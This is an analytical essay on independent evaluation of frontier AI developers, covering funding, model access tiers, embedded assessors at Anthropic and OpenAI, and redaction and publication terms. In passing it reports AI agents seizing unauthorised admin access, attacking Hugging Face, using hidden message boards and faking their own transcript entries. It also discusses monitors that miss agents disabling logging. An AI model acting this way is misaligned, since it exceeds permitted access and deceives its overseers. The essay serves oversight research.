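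A voluntary fund may also struggle to raise enough money. Suppose there are four developers, and every $1 that one of them contributes makes the whole industry more credible, which is worth $0.40 to each developer. The contribution produces $1.60 in total but returns only $0.40 to the company that made it, so each developer would rather let the others pay. The fund could reduce this problem by evaluating only its members' models, which would let customers see who had joined. But companies that refused to join would then go unevaluated, and they may be the ones that need evaluation most.

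A levy on developers would fund evaluators, but how it is charged affects incentives. If developers paid for each evaluation, they would have a reason to have fewer of them. Charging a percentage of revenue avoids this. At 0.1%, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would pay $500,000, so most of the money would come from much larger companies. Evaluators as a group would benefit when those companies grew, although any single report would have very little effect on an evaluator's own budget.

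A levy also gives more influence to whoever distributes the money. A government that wants its AI industry to grow quickly could favour undemanding evaluators, just as a developer could. Brundage and colleagues rightly mention political influence alongside commercial influence. A levy is safer if the members of the body that awards the grants serve fixed terms and ministers can't cut its budget because they dislike a report.

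## Access to models, records and staff

Even if a levy paid an evaluator's salaries, the developer would still decide whether the evaluator could read a training log or talk to the engineer who keeps it. The term "access" is also vague, since it can mean as little as three days of typing questions into a chat window.

### Three dimensions of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model itself, information about it, and time.

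*Model access* has three levels. With *black-box* access, the evaluator can only send prompts and read outputs. This can include access to unreleased versions from different stages of training, a version that never learned to refuse harmful requests, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). With *grey-box* access, the evaluator can also use its own data to fine-tune the model and see some of the model's internal workings, including the probability it gives each possible next word. *White-box* access lets the evaluator read and change the model's internal states freely. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried this on a model whose weights were secret.

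*Model information* covers the training data, the tools and settings the model will be used with, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. A developer can disclose a little or a lot about each. For test results, it might only confirm that its findings don't contradict the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did for METR, or it might share full reports and transcripts.

The *time* outside evaluators get with a model ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that appeared to have given more than 20 days, but developers have since given more for embedded evaluations.

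Charnock and colleagues combine these dimensions into three levels. Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information, Level 2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and Level 3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. Even Level 1 gives evaluators at least 20 business days. The researchers, who had to infer current practice from public documents, think Level 2 is clearly within developers' reach today.

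More of one kind of access only partly makes up for less of another. For example, a complete description of the training data won't reliably reveal a *backdoor* (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour), but access to the model's internals makes one much easier to find. An evaluator with only five days can't make much use of 1,000 pages of records.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

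Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 attempts at a task. An evaluator that can run 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. If users gave the released model a million such tasks a day, it would do the dangerous thing about 100 times a day.

An evaluator with grey-box access can see the model's probabilities, so it can calculate how likely a particular answer is instead of waiting for the model to produce it. However, the evaluator has to know which answer to look for.

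A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may look just like one that can't. Evaluators can more easily tell the two apart if they can turn off the safeguards, read the chain of thought or fine-tune the model to answer. Good behaviour is even harder to interpret if the model may have recognised the test. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception, and full transcripts of the developer's own tests could help settle such questions.

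Limited access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose an evaluator runs 40 tests on a harmless model, each with a 5% chance of producing an alarming result by luck. The chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. If the evaluator has time to repeat each alarming test and counts only results that recur, the chance falls to just under 10%.

Repeating a test won't correct an evaluator's misunderstanding of the product. An evaluator might correctly find that a model gives dangerous instructions with its filters off, but wrongly conclude that the public could get them, because it doesn't know the developer has a filter that would block them. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to share information about their safeguards, because otherwise they may have to answer alarming but mistaken reports.

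### METR inside Anthropic

METR had substantial access to Anthropic's documents before any METR staff worked on site at the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February 2026 risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For its joint exercise with four developers, METR also had access to each participant's most capable internal model, including raw chains of thought. The exercise covered each company as a whole and wasn't tied to model release dates, so it could include models that might never be released to the public.

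Questions and documents work well when evaluators already know what to ask, and embedding evaluators in the company is meant to help when they don't. Anthropic describes the aim of embedding as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in October, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, Reuters reports. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This permission may matter more than the hardware, because an employee who notices something odd can mention it to them without first asking whether METR is allowed to know, unless it falls into one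 of the excluded categories.

Those categories are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network). Excluding customer data protects people who never agreed to have outsiders read their conversations, but makes it harder to check how often safeguards fail in ordinary use. Excluding privileged information is normal, though a company could extend the exclusion to awkward discussions by copying in a lawyer.

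The exclusion of architectural details is the most debatable. According to the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The stakes will sometimes be high enough. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, reading the chain of thought would become a much weaker way to catch misbehaviour. An evaluator that couldn't see the design would have to rely on Anthropic to disclose the change.

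Anthropic also requires a barrier between the six and the rest of METR. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. The barrier makes leaks to rivals less likely, and it may be why developers let METR work with several of them. But the team loses the help of most of METR. If METR staff at OpenAI discovered a new way that agents evade monitoring, the barrier could make it harder for the two teams to notice that Anthropic's models were doing the same.

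So far only METR has this much access. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, which currently includes SecureBio, get whatever access Anthropic chooses to give them for a narrow investigation, and those in the middle tier get more information. According to Clubic, newer partners start with less access while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. That is a sensible way to build trust, as long as Anthropic doesn't also use the trial period to identify lenient evaluators.

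METR's November study of Anthropic's research suggests that the top tier provides real access. METR saw much evidence it found informative, though Anthropic redacted most of it from the published version.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI set a separate scope for each of its assessors. The table combines the terms in its announcement, as thezvi quotes them, with reporting by Mother Jones.

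| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records |
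| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment evaluations are | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | How training runs are going and how to fix unwanted behaviour | Model internals, which it analyses on its own software platform |

METR will look at reinforcement learning, the stage where a model is trained by trial, error and reward and might learn to cheat for a higher score. OpenAI also intends to have METR test its monitoring again, but as of November the two had only a preliminary agreement to do so.

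Outside evaluators can sometimes get deep access. OpenAI lists source code and training data among the resources assessors may receive if their evaluation needs them. Goodfire's analysis of model internals seems close to the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues had not seen anyone try as of January.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review the scope and quality of OpenAI's tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. This is shorter than the four months Apollo's team will spend at OpenAI, and the access is much narrower than METR's at Anthropic. It will be useful to know if the tests are thorough, but Transluce will have learned much less about problems elsewhere in the company.

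Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. All three are reasonable, but "intellectual property" could cover nearly everything interesting about how OpenAI trains a model. Anthropic's exclusion of architecture is easier for an outsider to understand and plan around.

OpenAI's right to approve individual team members has a similar weakness, because OpenAI could use it to reject an unusually persistent critic. A company has to check the people it lets near its most sensitive systems, but it would help if OpenAI could reject people only on security grounds and had to give the reason to the assessor's management.

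OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". The value of a dispute procedure depends largely on who makes the final decision. If an executive at the developer decides, the assessor can present its case but has little leverage. An outsider whom both sides trust would be better, as long as the decision came quickly, because a two-week dispute would take up a third of Transluce's time on site.

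Cooling-off periods usually make people wait before they move between an evaluator and a company it has assessed, or to a competitor. They make it harder to use an assessment to get a job at the company, and they give trade secrets time to become outdated. They can also discourage good people from taking part, since a specialist might reasonably decide that a six-week pilot isn't worth turning down related work for six months afterward.

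### Whether this is "employee-like access"

Several researchers think OpenAI's programme falls well short of what Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments are very narrow in scope and that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. She said no assessor can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

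Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Suppose 200 employees know something relevant, three of them know about a serious problem, and OpenAI approves 20. If OpenAI chose the 20 at random, there would be a 73% chance that it approved none of the three. OpenAI presumably picks people who know the subject, which improves the odds. But it could also leave out people who tend to complain, and an employee who wants to raise a problem discreetly is unlikely to do so if OpenAI has to be told first.

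Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's frontier assurance work, defended the programme on X, writing that assessors were getting "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally.

These replies reasonably answer the charge that the programme is superficial, but they don't show that the access is employee-like, because most employees don't need permission to talk to a colleague about work. The critics seem right about the promise. It is harder to say whether OpenAI should keep it exactly, especially for Slack. Staff who knew that outsiders could read their messages might write less candidly or move to another app, and the evaluators would then learn less than they hoped.

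Reuters reports that METR had proposed a more modest remedy in October, that developers allow private interviews with staff. Such interviews would help more than a longer list of approved contacts, as long as the company didn't learn who had said what.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees' willingness to talk also depends on what happened to colleagues who talked before them. The three employees OpenAI dismissed in October, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. In its first statement, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

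Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In his account, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He suspected that OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think.

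Balesni gave a similar account, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denied doing so.

OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers described. They also said that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns, that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations, and that they didn't want to argue over the details in public.

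Both sides could be sincere. Korbak may have told METR something that he considered part of his job and OpenAI considered confidential. If OpenAI had given its staff a written list of what they could tell METR, and promised not to punish anyone who kept to it, there would be less to argue about. Anthropic's standing permission to share, with named exceptions, comes closer to this.

The three also wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies, urging the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, but METR had lost its main technical contact at the company.

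### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most that an evaluator will leak something valuable to a rival, deliberately or not. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several companies may carry *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people pick up without writing it down, from one to another.

Even limited access to a model can reveal more than the developer intends. Researchers have used the probabilities a model returns to work out hidden details of its size and design. An evaluator that can fine-tune a model and inspect its filters will learn how to get around those filters, knowledge that would help criminals if it leaked. In an extreme case, a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that does not refuse requests to plan a cyberattack.

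Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage most of these risks. An evaluator can run many grey-box and white-box tests through an interface, without holding a copy of the weights. Developers can give visitors accounts that expire, limit each person to the records their work requires, and log every file they open. Other industries already use secure reading rooms and escorts for similar reasons.

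These precautions protect files better than they protect knowledge. A log shows that someone opened a document, but they still know what they read after their account expires. The barrier around METR's team and the possibility of cooling-off periods matter for this reason, and developers will probably continue to resist sharing architecture and training methods even with evaluators they trust. But a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

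Staff time also limits access. If each of six embedded evaluators needed five hours of help a week, they would take up 30 hours, or less than one full-time employee's week. A company like OpenAI could easily spare that much time overall, but it would be a serious burden if all 30 hours came from three engineers trying to finish a training run. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. A liaison saves time but can also become a gatekeeper, so evaluators should be able to contact other staff directly.

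Their more general argument is weaker. They suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks because companies often volunteer for outside assessments that no law requires. This shows only that developers find the access they now give worthwhile. They might not gain from giving more, since an evaluator's next request may be for something far more sensitive than anything it has seen.

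### Making access harder to withdraw

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's view that outside evaluators should have "formal arrangements and access commitments". Such a commitment helps an evaluator mainly if it limits what the developer can do after an unwelcome finding.

A *fixed term* helps if the developer can end it early only for stated reasons, such as a security breach. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are planned lengths, which are not necessarily guaranteed. Even with a guaranteed term, the evaluator still worries about getting the next one. Suppose access is worth 1 unit a week and the evaluator finds a serious problem at the end of week 20 of a 26-week term. The guarantee protects the 6 units left in that term. If the evaluator also hopes for another 26 weeks, it has 32 units at stake, and less than a fifth of them are protected.

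*Guaranteed renewal* would protect the rest, at least once. The developer may object that it would be stuck with an evaluator that proved careless or incompetent. One compromise is a short trial followed by a long guaranteed term, with a neutral person deciding whether any alleged breach is serious enough to end it. The developer could also make a binding decision on renewal halfway through, before it sees the draft findings.

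A *notice period* restricts the developer less but also gives the evaluator less protection. In the example, if the developer could leave at any time but had to give four weeks' notice, the evaluator would lose two of the remaining six weeks instead of all six. The four weeks left could be enough to finish an investigation. But the evaluator would have to keep its full access during those weeks, because otherwise the developer could stop answering questions on the first day and still comply with the notice period.

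*Written reasons for refusal* address cases where the agreement continues but the developer gradually reduces the evaluator's access. Suppose an evaluator makes 40 requests and the developer refuses eight. If seven of the eight concern the same training run, the evaluator can report that pattern without revealing anything confidential. Without written reasons, the developer can describe each refusal as a misunderstanding or a delay. In its October proposal, METR asks for openness about limits on access, and Apollo says its reports will include the questions it couldn't assess.

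An evaluator that can get only one of these terms should probably ask for protection at renewal, when it has the most to lose. Written reasons seem the easiest to get, since a developer with good reasons gives up little by stating them.

### Testing without an agreement

Researchers can avoid most of these negotiations by testing a released model as ordinary users. They choose their own questions without needing the developer's approval. But they can't start until the model is public, and prompt limits may leave them with too few results for a firm conclusion.

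When a developer openly releases a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune the model and study its internals as deeply as at Level 3, without the developer's permission. They still can't read the training records or interview the staff, so they may discover that the model behaves badly without being able to find out why.

A good safety test of a closed model often involves trying to get past its safeguards, which can look just like an attack to the developer. The developer might then close the researcher's account or threaten legal action. In a 2024 open letter, researchers asked for protection from both, which is usually called a *safe harbour*. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for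 the same work.

Deciding who qualifies for access as a researcher is difficult. A developer that makes the decision itself can leave out its critics, but accepting anyone who claims to be a researcher would also admit people who want help with a cyberattack. A university or an independent panel could vouch for researchers in advance, but that would be slow and would favour people with good connections. Alternatively, the developer could suspend suspicious accounts immediately and have someone independent review each suspension within a few days. This would delay honest researchers only briefly and give malicious users very little benefit.

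A safe harbour could help embedded evaluators, even though it wouldn't give anyone access to unreleased models, internal logs or interviews. If a developer declined to invite an organisation back, the organisation could still test that developer's released models without fear of losing its accounts, so it would risk a little less by publishing unwelcome findings.

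## The right to publish findings

Researchers who test a released model without any agreement can generally publish what they find. Embedded evaluators see far more, but nearly everything they learn starts out confidential, so what the public hears depends on the publication clauses in their agreements. People often describe these clauses as "editorial independence", but that phrase can cover very different terms.

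### Five kinds of control

A *non-disclosure duty* forbids the evaluator from revealing confidential information, which may include the fact that it did any testing. A *right to comment* lets the developer read a draft and suggest changes, which the evaluator can ignore. A *redaction right* lets the developer remove specified information, and an *approval right* lets it stop publication. A *right to delay* lets the developer postpone publication, normally while it fixes a problem.

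Suppose a developer tells the public that an automated monitor catches its AI agents when they try to switch off logging. An evaluator stages 50 attempts and finds that the monitor misses 14 of them because it doesn't read the ends of long transcripts (the records of what an agent did and how it reasoned). The evaluator concludes that the developer shouldn't rely on the monitor for long tasks.

| Clause | What the public would learn |
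|---|---|
| No restriction | The 28%, the cause and the conclusion |
| Non-disclosure duty | Nothing |
| Right to comment | All of it, perhaps with the developer's reply that few real tasks are that long |
| Redaction right over security details | The 28% and the conclusion, but not the cause |
| Redaction right over all non-public information | Perhaps only that the evaluator has doubts about the monitor |
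| Approval right | Whatever the developer agrees to, which may be nothing |
| 30-day delay | All of it a month later, along with news of any fix |

The two redaction rights in the table are very different, though they share a name. Hiding the cause is reasonable until the developer fixes the monitor, because anyone could use that information to help an agent escape notice. If the 28% figure is hidden too, readers get a conclusion without evidence, and the developer can dismiss that conclusion as the evaluator's opinion.

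A developer's right to approve a report can have most of its effect on the text without the developer ever refusing anything. An evaluator that expects a refusal may offer a milder sentence, such as "the monitor performed less well on longer tasks", which the developer will approve. Readers can't detect this softening, whereas a blacked-out passage would at least show them that the developer had removed something.

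A delay is the easiest of these controls to defend, but its length has to take the release date into account. If the delay lasts 30 days and the developer releases the model 10 days after the test, people will use the model for 20 days before they hear about the monitor. The evaluator could publish its conclusion by the release date and hold back only the cause until the fix is ready.

Withholding a report misleads outsiders more when they don't know that the evaluation took place. Suppose a developer commissions ten evaluations, three find serious problems, and it approves only the seven clean reports for publication. Readers wouldn't know that any reports were missing unless the developer had to announce each evaluation at the start, in which case they would notice the gap and might suspect problems.

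### The negotiations of October 2026

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two unnamed people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both privately wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

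Anthropic replied, in a fairly narrow denial, that this did not accurately describe *all* of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knows decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

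Reuters also saw a contract between a developer and an evaluator but did not name the developer. Contracts of this kind can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies put such clauses in most of their contracts. The clauses hardly matter to a firm that installs office software, which has no findings to publish, but an evaluator's findings may consist almost entirely of information that was confidential when the evaluator received it. If "confidential" means everything the developer hasn't already made public, the developer has something close to an approval right, even if the contract never uses the word "approval". Under that definition, the evaluator in the example would need the developer's consent to publish the 28% figure.

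The unnamed sources and OpenAI may therefore disagree less than they seem to. A company can truthfully say it doesn't want to approve the full text of a report while keeping the power to remove most of what is new in it. People close to a negotiation may have a stake in the outcome, so their account should be treated with some caution. But Anthropic's reply confirms that it wanted approval rights over at least some evaluators, and the contract shows that developers had already obtained strong restrictions.

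One of the sources said the two sides had also discussed having the developer's employees watch embedded teams at work. This would make it harder to take secrets out of the building, but it would also let the developer see a finding emerge and start disputing it before the evaluator had written it down. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access.

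### What METR and Apollo may publish

A week after the talks had reportedly moved on, Anthropic announced much better terms for METR than the sources had described. According to Clubic, METR can publish its analysis of the level of risk, incidents and the company's practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can insist on redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

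Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, provides for two public reports. One will cover whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers, and the other will cover evaluations, internal use and whether anyone would detect such behaviour. The agreement bans redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind that finding. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

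Anthropic's terms limit what it can remove, whereas OpenAI's limit its reasons for removing something, which are harder to check. A developer could sincerely believe that the 28% figure was confidential because it revealed how well the monitor works, and also be glad to see it removed. Apollo could hardly prove which was the real reason. With a list of categories, both sides can at least check whether it includes the performance of monitors. But nobody can foresee every secret, so a developer that has once failed to protect something important will probably ask for broader categories next time.

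Even narrow categories could cover most of the evidence behind one of METR's conclusions. Anthropic could then remove that evidence, and readers would have to rely on METR's right to object. That right is useful because an objection would embarrass Anthropic, but readers who can't see the missing passages can't judge who is correct. The right will also work best if METR uses it sparingly, and METR could then easily end up not using it at all.

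Other evaluators have weaker rights. Those in Anthropic's lowest tier need its consent to publish, while those in the middle tier can publish without it, subject to the same redactions as METR. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Clubic reports that Anthropic may consider giving SecureBio broader publication rights after the review. Anthropic can therefore still block the review that could earn SecureBio those rights. SecureBio would be under less pressure if Anthropic's approval right expired after one report, whatever that report concluded.

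OpenAI also treats some assessors differently from others. Apollo has a commitment to two reports with specified contents, while OpenAI says only that Goodfire will publish "learnings and findings" as the work goes on.

### When an employee is the source

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

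Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week in August. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and, if it finds one, publish the finding subject to any redactions. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest to something, but the announced terms don't specify how precisely Apollo can describe what that was. Apollo might be able to write that OpenAI declined to confirm that a monitor was running in August, or only that OpenAI declined one request for attestation, which would give readers almost no information.

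The rule is reasonable because the engineer may be wrong or repeating gossip about another team, and a report that relied on her word could do unfair damage. A formal attestation is also better evidence than a remark over lunch, because it commits the company to a statement that somebody may later show to be false.

But evaluators talk to staff partly to learn what nobody wrote down, and the rule restricts that information most. The rule also makes it harder to protect the person who spoke. If only five people knew that the monitor was off, OpenAI could infer from Apollo's request that one of them had probably talked. Apollo could reduce this risk by submitting its requests in batches. If it asked OpenAI to attest to 20 statements, 15 of them taken from documents, OpenAI couldn't be sure that the one about the monitor came from a person.

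### How METR judges redactions

Readers can't assess a passage they aren't allowed to see, but an evaluator that has seen it can assess it for them. METR did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judges the redactions by four criteria:

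- *Scope*: what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much of it.
- *Justification*: whether METR agrees with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly.
- *Balance*: whether the redactions weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency.
- *Materiality*: whether any redaction matters to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic made five redactions. It said four protected intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have cited operational security as well. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. However, it thought Anthropic could have released some information from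 one passage with little harm.

This verdict is favourable, and the corrections to the labels make it more believable, since an evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have made them. But the materiality criterion covers only redactions that bear on METR's disagreements with Anthropic. A redacted passage might be the reason METR agrees with Anthropic, and readers would want to know that too. METR partly addresses this by saying that the redacted information did not greatly influence its conclusions overall.

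Private correspondence leaves a bigger gap. Some of Anthropic's private answers led METR to soften its criticisms or drop them, and it marked the dropped ones as "resolved by private correspondence". In one case, METR had objected that Anthropic didn't adequately explain why its models had become more willing to help with AI safety research. Anthropic explained this privately and METR withdrew the objection, so readers know that a good explanation exists but not what it is. METR didn't review whether Anthropic should have published each of these answers.

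METR did publish some unflattering details from the same correspondence. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for signs that they rewarded power-seeking, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. It also disclosed methodological problems in its tests of whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. METR wrote that these problems made it slightly more worried about uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments. An evaluator with no right to use such answers could not have explained publicly why its opinion had changed.

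The criteria also apply only to text that somebody wrote and then removed. In a later review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR noted that the report contained no specific redactions. Anthropic may have had nothing sensitive to withhold there, or its staff may have left sensitive material out from the start. Counting redactions is a poor way to compare developers, because a report with five redactions may well be more open than one with none.

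### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

In METR's joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, but none had the right to approve the public report. METR wrote a private report for each company before writing the public one. The companies received a courtesy copy of the public report a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and to add information. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval before it could publish an evaluation.

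In the monitor example, these terms would have let METR publish its conclusion even if the developer objected, but METR would have needed permission to include the 28% figure. This is an improvement on an approval right. The developer also has some reason to give permission, because refusing would leave a critical conclusion published without the details that might have put it in context.

METR was unusually open about the weaknesses of these terms. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave without METR telling anyone. Readers know which four companies took part, but not whether a fifth left after seeing its private report. If the companies with the worst results were the most likely to leave, the published findings would make the industry look better than it is.

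The companies could also ask METR to remove information or make it anonymous. METR mentioned these changes only where it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged leaving out, without any note, some "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims. If a report describes a serious flaw at one of four companies without naming it, a customer with no other information has to assign each a 25% chance of being the one, and the company responsible has little to fear. Without anonymity, however, METR might not have been able to mention the flaw at all.

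METR also said that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the work. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but it would bias the findings if METR was less willing to drop flattering ones. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, although customers and regulators would want them and no clause prevented METR from making them.

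### The Hugging Face investigation

The inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face illustrates these pressures. On 28 July, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated more deeply, ideally by independent researchers, The Decoder reported. The proposal also covered how to share the findings, according to METR (2026). METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

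The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI added one on whether the benchmark the agents were attempting had contributed to their behaviour. Several of METR's other questions were out of scope, including whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were also out of scope. In 2025, OpenAI had described independent testing as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. The investigators chose their methods, but OpenAI strongly influenced which questions they could investigate.

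OpenAI also chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. It explained that an agent first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. But by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they compromised more of its infrastructure after 13 July. A day after publication, Greenblatt (2026), in a post also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gave the period OpenAI had set as 7 to 13 July, the dates that almost all of the evidence came from. Unlike a redaction, a limit on scope isn't visible in the text, so it was important that the investigators listed what they had not been allowed to examine.

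OpenAI agreed that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Almost everything the investigators learned was non-public, so the written terms nearly gave OpenAI the right to approve what they published. OpenAI could redact much more than Anthropic could under the categories it agreed with METR in October.

The planned two days on site turned into six because the investigators kept finding that their evidence was incomplete.

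| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, rising to about 285 | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% of activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% of activity on the agents' main message board |

OpenAI had selected the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators asked for more, and on the last evening they received a full copy of the message board, too late to study it properly. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. Two days later they proposed a wider set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI accepted the offer to go ahead without it, saying the full set would take substantially longer to assemble, and invited them back to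 work on what they had.

During the second visit, the evaluators tested how much of the activity was missing from the transcripts. They randomly sampled 100 messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could find the agent that had written the message for only three of those 15. They reported this in their next draft. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, confirmed that the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity, and on 12 August invited the evaluators back to see a more complete set.

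After the third visit, the evaluators could trace 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that had produced them. On that visit they also learned that some agents had faked entries in their own transcripts. If they had published after the planned two days, they would not have reported the faked entries, and any statement about how the agents behaved would have rested on a small sample that OpenAI had picked.

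The right to describe gaps in the evidence seems to have mattered a lot here. OpenAI could either give the investigators more data or let them report publicly that they lacked it, and it eventually gave them more. But it had been willing to accept the gaps in early August, so embarrassment can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's staff were still investigating the incident themselves and may have needed another week to find the records. The investigators called them very forthcoming.

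### What OpenAI removed and what the authors softened

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. Readers have to trust that these paraphrases are accurate, but the investigators weren't always sure what the original passages meant. They also revised the text away from OpenAI's office, so they could no longer check every passage against the evidence.

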